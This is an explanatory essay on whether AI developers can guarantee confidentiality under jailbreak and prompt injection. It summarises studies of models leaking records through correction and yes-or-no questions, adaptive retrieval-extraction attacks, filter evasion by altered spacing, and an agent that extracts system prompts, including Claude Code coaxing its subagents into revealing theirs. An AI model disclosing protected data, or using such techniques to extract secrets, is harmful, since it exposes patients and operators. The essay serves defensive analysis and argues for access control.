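# Whether AI developers can guarantee that a deployed model will not leak confidential information under jailbreak

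## What a guarantee of confidentiality would mean

A large language model is a program that reads text and writes a continuation of it. Chatbots, e-mail assistants and customer-service agents run on such models, and companies make them more useful by giving them access to confidential material such as hidden instructions, customer files and internal documents. A hospital that wants an assistant for its patients, or a bank that wants one for its account holders, will therefore want to know whether the supplier can guarantee that nobody will get the model to reveal information it should withhold.

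Whether a developer can guarantee confidentiality depends on whether the model can access the confidential information. If a patient's record is not in the model's training data, never appears in the text it reads, and cannot be reached through its tools, no prompt can make the model reveal it. If the model can access the record and a stranger can read its replies, the developer can report how often attacks succeeded in tests and promise to pay for damage, but no known method ensures that the model will keep the record secret against every possible prompt.

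Confidential information means anything that the developer, the operator or a third party wants to keep from the person who sees the model's output. The developer makes the model, and the operator is the organisation that runs a product on it, here the hospital or the bank. A leak is any output from which an unauthorised person learns confidential information, whether the output quotes it, gives part of it or only lets the person work it out.

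### One stream of text

Before the model answers, the operator's software assembles one long text, called the context. It usually begins with the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions on how the model should behave and is normally hidden from users. The conversation so far follows, along with any retrieved documents, notes from earlier sessions and results from tools such as a search engine. The software splits the context into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model uses the whole sequence to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the sequence, and the process repeats until the reply is complete.

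No step in this loop checks who is allowed to know what. An instruction not to disclose a diagnosis is more text in the sequence, and it only makes a reply that discloses the diagnosis less probable. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests and to put the operator's instructions before the user's, but this training also only shifts probabilities. A jailbreak is a prompt by which a user gets the model to do what its training or instructions forbid. In a 2026 explainer by the German public broadcaster Deutschlandfunk, the technology journalist Eva Wolfangel says that the maker's rules and the user's input are both just text to a chatbot, so it has to weigh each time which is more plausible or important.

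A hospital database, by contrast, checks permissions before returning any data. When a receptionist's account requests psychiatric notes, the software looks up the account in a table of permissions and returns an error if the required permission is missing. A moving story in the request doesn't change the result, because the check uses only the account's permissions.

Databases once had a weakness that looks much like the one in language models. In an SQL injection (SQL is the standard language for querying databases), an attacker types part of a command into a web form, and the database executes it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database cannot interpret the text as an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's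 National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models cannot be fixed this way, because inside the model there is "only ever 'next token'" and no separate category of data to protect. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix the weakness.

In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) tried to build the missing boundary between instructions and data into the model's architecture. In an ordinary model, a token enters as the same list of numbers (its embedding) whether it comes from the operator's instructions or a pasted document, and only the surrounding wording or special marker tokens indicate which. They rotated the embeddings of all data tokens by a fixed angle, so that the difference is present from the first layer on, and then trained the models in the usual way, with no examples of attacks. The average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one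 set of text tasks with planted instructions, and from 45.6% to 28.1% on a harder set. This is a real gain from a small change, but it falls far short of what a parameterised query achieves. The method also helps least against jailbreaks. A chat user's message is supposed to steer the model, so labelling it as data doesn't solve the problem, and the paper leaves general-purpose chatbots outside its scope.

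Security people disagree on whether prevention is impossible. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, treats it as known that it is, in the general case. A reader commented that the paper behind this claim concerns jailbreaks and proves nothing about injected text, and that other architectures seem possible. The reader has a point about the proof, but it does not help a hospital buying a model today.

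### Where the secret lies, and who is after it

The system prompt is the most exposed place for confidential information, since its text is in the context of every conversation. It may hold business rules, unreleased product names or, if the operator is careless, passwords. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a claimed leak is real. Deutschlandfunk reports that a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator published about 120,000 characters of text that he said was the system prompt of Anthropic's model Fable 5, and that Anthropic denied it.

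The context can also contain other people's data. Suppose the hospital's software loads the whole day's appointment list so that the assistant can answer any caller, and the system prompt contains an instruction to discuss only the caller's own appointment. Any caller who successfully jailbreaks the assistant could then get the full list. One remedy is access control, in which software outside the model loads only the caller's own entry.

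A third place for confidential information is any source the model can reach through tools, such as a mailbox, a document store or a customer database. The secret is absent from the context until the model requests it, but David C advises designers to assume the worst case, that an attacker who controls the model's output has direct access to the same tools.

The last possible source of a leak is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and used in every computation. Whole passages of the training data can be recovered from them. An operator cannot remove such a passage by editing a prompt, and usually cannot know it is there.

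A user can attack these places by jailbreaking the model. An outsider can attack them without using the chat, by planting text in an e-mail, web page or uploaded file that the model will read. In this second attack, called prompt injection, the model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV for the screening software to approve it. An e-mail containing instructions for an assistant to search the mailbox and send the results elsewhere is more worrying for confidentiality.

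The difference matters to the operator because a jailbreaking user seeks data they are not allowed to see, whereas the user in an injection attack is usually the victim and is fully entitled to the data. A rule that limits each user to their own records therefore gives no protection against injection, and the user may notice nothing. Security engineers call the underlying fault a "confused deputy", meaning a program that someone with low privileges tricks into using its high privileges. Engineers can repair this fault in ordinary software, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for one.

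### Absolute, statistical and contractual guarantees

An *absolute guarantee* is a claim that no permitted input will produce a leak. The parameterised query comes with a guarantee of this kind, that user text will never run as a command. This holds even for inputs nobody has thought of, because it follows from how the database engine works rather than from a list of attacks that failed.

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why language models have no comparable guarantee. In earlier research on image classifiers, the attacker could change each pixel by no more than a small fixed amount, so researchers could sometimes prove that no allowed change would alter the classifier's answer. With a language model, the attacker can write anything, and behaviour such as "harmful" output has no formal definition. Existing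 defences train against known attacks, add filters or scramble the input, and Rando and colleagues find that none provides security that can be formally quantified. Confidentiality is slightly easier to check than harm in general, because a program can detect whether a particular account number appears in a reply, though it cannot so easily detect whether a reader could infer the number from the reply.

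A *statistical bound* is a claim that leaks occur at no more than a stated rate on a stated kind of input. It is based on a measured rate. Schneier quotes the system card (the test report a developer publishes with a model) for Anthropic's Opus 5, released in July 2026. In a prompt-injection test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases on the first attempt and in 2.0% within 15 attempts. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 3.1% and 20.0%. An attack counts as successful in such a test if the injected instruction worked, whether or not any secret was at stake.

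A measured success rate can bound the true rate only for inputs like those in the test, and the bound must allow for the sample size. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attack on the model in 129 browser scenarios. Attackers choose their inputs, so those scenarios are not a random sample of all attacks. Even if they were, a true success rate of up to about 2.3% would be compatible with that result at 95% confidence.

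A *contractual promise* commits the supplier to take certain measures, or to pay if a leak occurs. Suppose the supplier agrees to encrypt the hospital's records, report any breach within three days and pay damages up to a fixed sum. The supplier can keep this promise even if the model leaks. The contract determines who bears the cost and gives the supplier a reason to be careful, and a patient whose diagnosis is leaked may get some money.

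### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A low rate per attempt sounds reassuring until one asks how many attempts an attacker gets. Let each attempt succeed with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of extracting the information, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A script can make a thousand attempts in an afternoon. To keep the total risk over those attempts to 1%, the supplier would need a success rate per attempt of about one in 100,000.

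The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and published figures show how much that assumption leaves out. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates at one, ten and 100 attempts for Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model. VentureBeat gives figures for Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without added safeguards. The table lists these with the Gray Swan results for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, along with the formula's predictions from the first-attempt rates.

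| Model | First attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |

The formula overestimates every time, probably because a first-attempt success rate is an average over targets of very different difficulty. For example, an attack on 1,000 patient records might have an average success rate of 0.1% per attempt. If every record leaks at that rate, a thousand attempts on each will extract about 632 of them. If one record leaks on every attempt and the other 999 never do, the average is the same but the attacker gets only one record.

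Estimating a separate rate for each target errs in the opposite direction. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, ran an attack that randomly alters letters and capitals on 159 harmful requests to OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. From 100 attempts per request, the formula predicted that 77% of the requests would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts, but 93% did. The formula assigns a rate of zero to any request that never succeeds in the first 100 attempts, and so treats it as permanently safe. But a request with a true rate of one in 300 has about a 72% chance of never succeeding in 100 attempts, and a 96% chance of succeeding within 1,000. Feng and colleagues instead fitted a distribution of rates across all requests, which raised the prediction to 89%. In their model, the share of requests that have never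 succeeded after *n* attempts shrinks roughly as *n* to a fixed negative power. That is slower than the simple formula implies, and the risk keeps growing however many attempts are made.

Attempts also have to differ from one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a test in which a hundred attempts used the same prompt on a model with its randomness switched off, so they amounted to a single attempt. When randomness is left on, as it is in many products, repeating the same prompt can be enough. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small, old open model, in their original wording. None succeeded with one reply per request, but when the model gave 100 replies to each, half the requests produced at least one reply that the stricter of their automated judges counted as a success. Some of the replies were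 incoherent or off topic, so the true figure may be lower, but a single refusal was clearly poor evidence of what the model would do next time.

The formula gives the thousandth attempt the same chance of success as the first, but an attacker can learn from each refusal and adjust the next prompt to the defence. Anyone who finds a prompt that works can share it, and the 0.1% success rate no longer applies to the people who copy it. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the formula may not describe such adaptive attacks. The operator can also affect the odds, because failed attempts leave traces in the logs and software can suspend the account behind them.

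Finally, *p* depends on the setting as well as the model. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat, but in the graphical interface the attack success rate at 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with added safeguards. A bank can therefore infer very little from a supplier's coding result about an assistant that will click through web pages for the bank's customers.

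## Personal records protected only by an instruction

An operator that puts several people's records into the system prompt, along with a rule against disclosing them, depends on the model to follow the rule every time. Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, measured how often models follow such a rule. The study focused on Apertus v1.5, a Swiss model that hospitals and public bodies can run on their own machines because its developers publish the weights. It comes in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (8B and 70B). The study put the same requests to ten models from five other open families: Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 4, EuroLLM and Olmo 3.

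### Three records and a rule

Each test simulated a service such as a hospital's patient portal. The system prompt described the service and contained three invented records, one for the logged-in user and two for other people. Each record gave a name, date of birth, address, Swiss social security number, e-mail address, bank account number, diagnosis and file number. The rule named the logged-in user and instructed the model to give personal data only to the person it belonged to. It prohibited sharing anyone else's data, even in part, in translation or as a summary. No software outside the model checked the replies.

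The 90 scenarios combined five services (the hospital, a company's HR department, a tax office, a health insurer and a municipal social service) with three languages for the rule and six for the request. The attacker was an ordinary user who knew another person's name and wrote one or two sentences, without any jailbreak text. A program counted a leak if the reply contained any of the protected person's details other than the name. For replies such as "yes" or "no", it checked whether the answers matched the records more often than guesses would.

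Most models refused when the user directly asked for another person's social security number and diagnosis. Apertus 70B leaked information in 4% of these requests and Apertus 8B in 26%. When the user instead stated a wrong value and asked the model to confirm or correct it, the rates rose to 95% and 96%, respectively. The wrong numbers were random and shared almost no digits with the true ones, so a model that corrected them had to supply the whole number.

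The table gives results for five of the twelve models with their reasoning mode off. The first four columns of figures show the percentage of requests that led to a leak. The last two show the percentage of yes-or-no answers that were right, where guessing would score about 50%.

| Model | Direct request | Correct a wrong value | Same, stricter rule | Translate, summarise or export | "Is the diagnosis X?" | "Born before me?" |
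|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 26 | 96 | 93 | 61 | 93 | 71 |
| Apertus 70B | 4 | 95 | 88 | 91 | 93 | 64 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0 | 66 | 21 | 10 | 74 | 59 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 55 | 81 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 45 | 96 |

The stricter rule described the correction trick and forbade the model to confirm, correct or complete details about other people, even if the user had already given a wrong value. This helped Qwen3 32B a good deal but Apertus hardly at all. In 30% of the leaks that remained, Apertus replied that it could not confirm or correct the value and then stated the true one. With reasoning on, Apertus 8B often mentioned the rule in its reasoning before a leak but applied it only to the other fields, as if correcting a number did not disclose it.

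Apertus's developers also publish checkpoints from successive stages of training, so Otroshi Shahreza could compare leak rates across stages. The 8B model leaked in 71% of correction requests after supervised fine-tuning, 82% after reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, and 97% after training on preferences between replies. Over the same stages, its score for agreement with the developers' charter, which calls for safeguarding personal information, rose from 33 to 57. A hospital that chose a checkpoint by its charter score would therefore have picked a leakier one. The study cannot show that any particular stage caused the rise in leaks.

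### Answers that contain no identifier

Both sizes of Apertus correctly answered 93% of the yes-or-no questions about diagnoses. The records used only eight diagnoses, so a user could find the right one with at most seven such questions if the answers were accurate.

A guardrail filter that checks replies for protected items, such as a social security number or the name of a disease, would let all of these answers through, because "yes" matches none of them. The user learns the diagnosis from the question and the answer together. The operator could block every one-word answer, but then patients could not get one about their own appointments. A second model that judges the question along with the reply would probably catch many of these leaks, but it would also make errors.

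Even a refusal can leak information. With reasoning on, Qwen3 32B refused to say whether a person had a mental-health diagnosis for 75% of people who had one and 25% of people who did not. It answered "no" for most of the remaining people without a diagnosis. If half the people had a diagnosis, a refusal would raise the user's estimate from 50% to 75%. A filter that blocked replies only when they revealed confidential information would leak information in the same way.

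The study also tested requests for values that the model had to work out from a record, such as the age difference between the user and another person. To account for lucky guesses, Otroshi Shahreza repeated each question with a second record in which one changed field altered the correct answer, and measured how often a model got both right. Apertus 8B answered both correctly in 26% of pairs without reasoning and 91% with it. Qwen3 32B's rate rose from 25% to 69% with reasoning, while its leaks on direct requests for the same fields fell from 13% to 1%. A supplier that tested only direct requests would have concluded that reasoning made Qwen3 32B safer.

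A model's reasoning can leak data too. Models with a reasoning mode write out their reasoning before the answer, and some products display this text, store it in logs or return it to the program that called the model. Olmo 3.1 32B almost never disclosed protected data in its answers, but the data appeared in its reasoning in about half of its replies. Adding an instruction not to repeat personal data while reasoning did not significantly reduce such disclosures in any model. Olmo 3 7B restated someone else's record in 32% of its replies to a question about a form's deadline, which did not involve anyone's data.

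### Whether a resistant model is enough

Gemma 4 31B disclosed no identifier in any of the 270 correction requests, so a hospital that chose it would prevent most of the leaks in the table. But when the model told users whether another person was born before them, it was right 96% of the time. Always answering "no" would have scored 59% on the full set of these questions, so Gemma must have been using the protected birth dates. The rule forbade partial disclosure, and birth order partially discloses a date of birth.

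One such answer reveals little, but a series of answers could reveal a person's exact birth date if the model also compared it with any date the user chose. The people in the study were born between 1952 and 2003, a span of about 19,000 days. Each answer would halve the remaining range, so 15 correct answers would give the exact day. Otroshi Shahreza did not test this. With reasoning on, Gemma 4 31B answered only 4% of the questions about derived values, so it might well refuse to make these comparisons.

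The model leaked nothing in 270 correction requests, but by the same calculation as for the browser test of Opus 5, its true leak rate on requests of that kind could still be as high as about 1.1%. The result also did not predict what the same model would do when the user asked about birth order. An absolute guarantee would have to cover every question whose answer depends on the record, including questions that no tester has written.

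The study's limits could make its figures too high or too low. All twelve models have open weights, and the largest commercial models might leak less. The records were synthetic, a language model wrote the requests, and the rule was the only defence, whereas a real portal would normally have others. But the users did not try to jailbreak the models, and an attacker who did would presumably extract more.

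### Records that arrive by search

A hospital has too many records to paste into a system prompt, so its assistant would more likely use retrieval-augmented generation. Software converts each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the user's question, and copies the few documents with the closest numbers into the model's context. Unless someone adds a permission check, the search ignores who is asking, so users can bring other patients' records into the context by asking about them. An instruction in the system prompt then has to protect the whole collection.

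In *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, He, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how well an instruction protects records. They connected a collection of 1,000 medical dialogues to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3. Each query brought ten dialogues into the context, so 100 perfectly chosen queries could have extracted the whole collection. The attacker could only write queries, about 300 in total, and read the replies. A dialogue counted as extracted if a reply reproduced it almost word for word.

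When the system prompt prohibited disclosure, five older attacks extracted nothing from Claude or GPT-4o mini, though some extracted up to 18% of the dialogues from the other two models. He and colleagues then used an attack that adapts to its target. One language model proposes ways of asking for the retrieved text, another scores the target's replies, and the best wording so far guides the next round. This stage took fewer than 16 queries on average against Gemini. The attack then explores the collection, starting with random text to retrieve a first dialogue and using what it finds to write queries for similar ones.

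With the rule, the adaptive attack extracted 34% of the dialogues from the system with Claude, only slightly less than the 36.5% it extracted without the rule. It extracted between 46% and 49% from the other systems. The rule stopped three of the older attacks on Claude, which had extracted between 6% and 11% without it.

Filters on the output did little better. One compared the reply with the retrieved documents and blocked close matches, but the attacker got past it by asking for the text with altered letter spacing. Summarising the documents before the model read them stopped word-for-word extraction, but much of the meaning survived. It also made the answers worse, and a judge preferred them to the ordinary ones only about 20% of the time. Similarly, the filter in *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduced long copied passages to zero, but an attacker with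 three queries still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from a system running Qwen3-8B.

The four models in the medical test are old, but newer ones leak too. In *LeakDojo*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran six attacks on retrieval systems built on 14 models. On a collection of company e-mails, the best attack extracted 83% of the maximum obtainable with 200 queries from GPT-5.1 and 88% from Gemini 3 Flash, but only 7% from DeepSeek-V3, so results from one model are a poor guide to another. Models that followed instructions better tended to leak more. This is a correlation, but a possible explanation is that the attacker's request to repeat the documents is also an instruction.

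Organisations rarely publish the details of a leak, so it is hard to tell how often such attacks happen outside laboratories. In a survey of 1,331 customised versions of ChatGPT, cited by He and colleagues, 618 leaked their uploaded files, including a bank's internal audit records.

### The portal rebuilt with access control

An operator could ask the model to check permissions itself. Otroshi Shahreza tested this by allowing a person's registered representative to receive that person's data, as an exception to the rule. With reasoning on, Qwen3 8B disclosed the data to 96% of registered representatives, but also to 28% of users not named in the record. It disclosed the data in 91% of cases when a user logged in under a partner's account claimed to be the representative. Gemma 4 31B made no such mistakes in these tests. Ordinary software can check permissions without relying on the model's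 judgement.

Suppose Anna and Bruno are patients at the same hospital, and Anna wants Bruno's diagnosis. In the rebuilt portal, her request goes through the following steps.

1. Anna logs in. The login service checks her password and second factor, and creates a session linked to her patient number.
2. She types a message. The server takes the patient number from the session and ignores any name or number in the message.
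3. The server sends the database a fixed query for the record with that patient number. Nothing that Anna has typed is part of the query.
4. The database returns Anna's record, and the server assembles a context from the system prompt, her record and her conversation.
5. The model generates a reply from this context, and the server sends it to Anna.

Bruno's record plays no part in any of these steps. Let *m* be Anna's message, *a* her record and *b* Bruno's. For any other contents *b′* that Bruno's record might have had,

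Pr(reply | *m*, *a*, *b*) = Pr(reply | *m*, *a*, *b′*)

The equation means that every possible reply is exactly as likely whatever Bruno's record contains. It holds for every message, including jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet, because Anna's message can change what the model does with the context but cannot add Bruno's record to it. It also holds over a long conversation. Anna may adapt each message to the previous reply, but that reply didn't depend on Bruno's record, so her next message doesn't either. She therefore has no chance of extracting the record, however many times she tries.

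The requests that worked before now reveal nothing. If Anna offers a wrong social security number for Bruno, the model can't correct it because it doesn't have the true one. It may guess his diagnosis correctly, but it would have made the same guess if his diagnosis had been different. For the same reason, Anna can no longer learn anything from a refusal. The argument also applies to methods that no filter would look for, such as recovering a secret from a model's answers to unrelated questions.

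Otroshi Shahreza ran a similar control with no records in the context. None of the seven models tested disclosed any protected data in 90 direct requests and 90 correction requests each. This is a weaker measurement than Gemma's 270 correction requests without a leak, since zero in 90 is compatible with a true rate of about 3%. Confidence here comes from keeping the records out of the context, and the test only confirms that this works as expected.

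This guarantee is absolute but limited. It covers Bruno's record in Anna's session, but not Anna's own data or anything in the system prompt. It has to come from the hospital, as operator, because it depends on the hospital's software. It would still hold if the model's developer made the model far worse at following rules.

### What still has to be trusted

The guarantee depends on the login being secure. Someone who has Anna's phone and password will get Anna's record, and the model cannot distinguish that person from Anna. Telling the chatbot that one is using a partner's account worked well on Qwen3 8B, but it no longer has any effect.

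The query code must always take the patient number from the session. In a common design, the model has a lookup tool and fills in the number itself. A jailbroken model could then fill in Bruno's number, so the server has to overwrite or reject any number the model supplies. If the portal uses search, the software must first remove every document Anna isn't allowed to see, and then rank the rest. For a representative who may handle Bruno's bills but not his health data, the query should leave out the diagnosis. When the study left that distinction to Qwen3 32B with reasoning on, the model gave the diagnosis to 59% of such representatives.

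Programmers often store replies in a cache so that the system does not have to generate them twice. If the cache files a reply under the question alone, Anna may ask "When is my next appointment?" and receive the answer generated for Bruno. The cache has to file replies by patient as well.

Memory can leak records in a similar way. In one of Otroshi Shahreza's tests, the user's second message asked what the model had found. The software loaded only the user's own record for that message, but the conversation still contained the reasoning from the first reply, which included another person's record. In conversations where the first answer had withheld that record, Olmo 3 7B revealed part of it in 8 of 57 second answers and Apertus 8B in 2 of 22. Retrieving only the correct record does not prevent a leak if the context already contains someone else's, so the portal needs to start a new conversation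 whenever the user or the user's permissions change. It must also keep notes from earlier sessions separate for each patient.

Deleted records can also survive. Liu and colleagues describe work showing that search indexes may keep a deleted document's numerical form, and that someone with access to those numbers can partly reconstruct the text until the operator rebuilds the index. Anna cannot reach the numbers through the chat, but an intruder in the hospital's network might.

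The hospital must also keep patient records out of the model's training data and decide what belongs in a record. If Anna's file mentions that her brother Bruno has bipolar disorder, the query that loads her file will also load his diagnosis.

Programmers can make ordinary software mistakes in any of these places, and some do. But an engineer can look for them without a collection of jailbreaks, by reading the query code and running an automatic test that logs in as Anna and checks that Bruno's record never reaches the context.

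Some assistants need several patients' records at once. To tell a ward doctor which patients need a new prescription, for example, an assistant needs the records of every patient on the ward in its context. Access control can restrict the doctor to that ward's patients, but a malicious instruction hidden in a referral letter could still cause the assistant to send their records to someone else. Preventing that requires information-flow control, which restricts where data may go after the model has read it.

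## Hidden system prompts recovered from 41 commercial models

Access control can keep one patient's record out of another patient's session, but the system prompt must be in every session because the model needs the operator's instructions. Operators often treat this prompt as a trade secret and include a line forbidding the model to reveal it, but such lines failed early on. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) reports that secret system messages were extracted from Microsoft's Bing Chat and Anthropic's Claude, and concludes that "prompts are not secrets".

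In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the extraction of system prompts with an agent, a language model that works through a task over many steps by itself. They ran it against 41 commercial models in January 2026 and report that it recovered the system prompts of all 41. The evidence is good for a few products, but for most of the 41 it is doubtful that the agent found a hidden prompt at all.

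### Up to twenty attempts per model

The agent, JustAsk, has 28 conversational strategies that Zheng and colleagues wrote in advance. Half use a single message, such as one that asks for the instructions in an unusual format or gives a plausible reason for needing them. The other half use several messages, and many of these start with a harmless question and approach the instructions in small steps. JustAsk gets up to 20 attempts per model and learns which strategies work on that model, but it does not change the strategies.

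Before each attempt, JustAsk scores every strategy and picks the one with the highest score. The score is the strategy's success rate so far plus a bonus that shrinks as JustAsk uses it more:

score = *r* + √2 × √(ln *N* / *n*)

Here *r* is the success rate, *n* is the number of attempts with this strategy, and *N* is the number of attempts with all strategies. Suppose after ten attempts one strategy has worked three times out of six, and another has failed in its only attempt. The first scores 0.5 + 0.88 = 1.38 and the second 0 + 2.15 = 2.15, so JustAsk chooses the second, which has been tried less. After two more failures, the second strategy's score would fall to 1.29, below the first's 1.41.

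Of the 41 models, 85% met the success criterion on the first attempt. The 12 models with closed weights took 4.8 messages on average, the 23 with open weights took 2.4, and the six community fine-tunes (open models that other people have retrained) took 1.3. OpenAI's GPT models took the most messages, 11 in one case. In a separate test on Claude Sonnet 4 with a known prompt, a plain request with no strategy came closer to the real text within three attempts than JustAsk did. JustAsk did better only with five or more attempts.

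### What the success criterion measures

JustAsk can't compare the extracted texts with the real prompt, so it compares them with each other. Software turns each text into a list of numbers and calculates how similar two lists are, with 1 as the maximum. The consistency score is the average of two such similarities, one between repeated extractions with the same strategy and one between extractions with different strategies. A score of at least 0.7 counts as a success.

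All 41 models met this criterion, but Zheng and colleagues set the threshold after examining the scores, and the lowest of the 41 was 0.715. At a threshold of 0.75, 90.2% of the models would have counted as successes, and at 0.85, only 46.3%. It is also unclear how many models went through both comparisons. The appendix lists both similarities for every model, but according to the caption, the researchers recorded the first for only two models and the second for 32.

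A more serious problem is that consistent answers can still be false, because a model can invent the same prompt twice. In the paper's worked example, two replies with a similarity of 0.891 each name the model's maker, list principles such as helpfulness and honesty, and mention refusing harmful or illegal requests. Almost any commercial chatbot would describe itself this way, with or without a hidden prompt. By Zheng and colleagues' classification, 68% of the extractions contained little more than the model's identity and generic guidelines, 29% contained detailed rules, and only one, from xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, contained actual prompt text.

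Some of the models may have had no hidden prompt to extract. Zheng and colleagues reached them through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' APIs. A program that uses a model through an API normally supplies its own system prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts*, updates to the prompt in its Claude apps do not apply to the API. Alex Albert, then Anthropic's head of developer relations, wrote in an August 2024 post that the system prompt "does not affect the API", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models’ behavior*. JustAsk's result for Claude Opus 4.5 was therefore probably a description of behavior the model had learned in training. Other developers may add hidden text to API requests, as xAI apparently did with Grok.

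Eleven of the 41 models also named the wrong developer at least once. Step3, made by the Chinese company StepFun, named its maker as StepFun, DeepSeek or OpenAI depending on the strategy, and still passed with a consistency score of 0.770. StepFun is very unlikely to have written a system prompt that named a competitor. Zheng and colleagues attribute these errors to training data that included other models' output. That is plausible, but it would also mean that the "extracted" identity did not come from a hidden prompt.

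### Checks against real prompts

Developers sometimes dispute a claimed leak on these grounds. In April 2025, the CERT Coordination Center, a US clearing house for software flaws, published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*. It includes a statement from DeepSeek that the "system prompt" in the reported example was a hallucination, meaning the model had made it up. DeepSeek may well have been right, but it would have had a reason to say this even if the leak were real. Outsiders could not check its claim, just as they could not check Anthropic's denial about Fable 5.

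An independent copy of a system prompt can confirm whether an extracted version is accurate. xAI had published Grok's system prompt, and JustAsk's extraction had a similarity of 0.89 to it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, offers a better check. Its main agent and several subagents each have their own prompt, and the software package that users install contains those prompts. Other people had decompiled the package, or turned it back into readable code. For the subagent that explores files, JustAsk's version had a similarity of 0.94 to the decompiled prompt, and both versions prohibited creating, modifying or deleting files.

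Claude Code disclosed its real system prompt when asked directly, and when its subagents refused to disclose theirs, it used an extraction strategy to persuade them. This did Anthropic little harm, since anyone who could decompile the package already had the text. Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI are similar assistants with public source code. JustAsk's extractions scored 0.87 for Gemini CLI and 0.67 for Codex CLI.

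In tests with known prompts, Zheng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between the consistency score and similarity to the real text. This supports using the score to measure how complete an extraction is when a prompt exists, but the score does not help distinguish a model with a hidden prompt from one without.

An operator can get clearer evidence of whether its own product leaks by putting a random 12-digit number in a test copy of the prompt. If the number appears in a reply, the model cannot plausibly have invented it. Zheng and colleagues first tried something similar with fake access keys, but stopped because the keys "proved impractical to extract". Their published results therefore cover the gist of a prompt, and exact strings seem to have been harder to get. A real password in the prompt would still be at risk, because an attacker who wanted it would concentrate on it and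 would need to succeed only once.

### How much an instruction helps

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether adding instructions to a prompt could protect it. They gave four models known prompts and measured how similar the extracted text was to the original. One version of the prompts had no protection, another had a single sentence asking the model not to share its configuration, and a third had a 2,500-character warning that described JustAsk's strategies.

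| Model | No protection | Plain instruction | Attacks described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The plain instruction reduced average similarity by 6.0%, and the warning by 18.4%. Because every score stayed above 0.5, Zheng and colleagues conclude that attackers can still extract substantial information. They also regard 18.4% as the practical limit for protection by prompt alone.

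Neither conclusion is reliable. The researchers built the test prompts from the descriptions that JustAsk had collected earlier, so the prompts consisted largely of the usual principles and refusals. A model that kept its prompt secret but described its ordinary behaviour would produce something similar. The test did not include a control without a system prompt, so it cannot show what score would correspond to no leak. The upper limit comes from a single hand-written warning. *PSM* (2025) instead uses a language model to write and repeatedly improve a protective suffix, with the constraint that the product must remain useful. An operator can do this without access to the model's weights, and the result might protect better than a hand-written warning.

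The choice of similarity measure also matters a great deal. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) took an instruction for an agent to open the user's calendar and summarise upcoming meetings, and reversed it so that the agent must refuse. A common measure of text similarity scored the reversed instruction 96.72 out of 100, but scored a reformatted version with the same meaning only 86.53.

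Measures that compare whole sentences are better but can still mislead. A similarity of 0.7 does not mean that the attacker has 70% of the prompt. In one attack on an agent that operates a phone, sentence similarity was 74 out of 100 although the attack had recovered none of the prompt's key terms, such as its specific concepts and constraints. Li and colleagues' scale differs from JustAsk's, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

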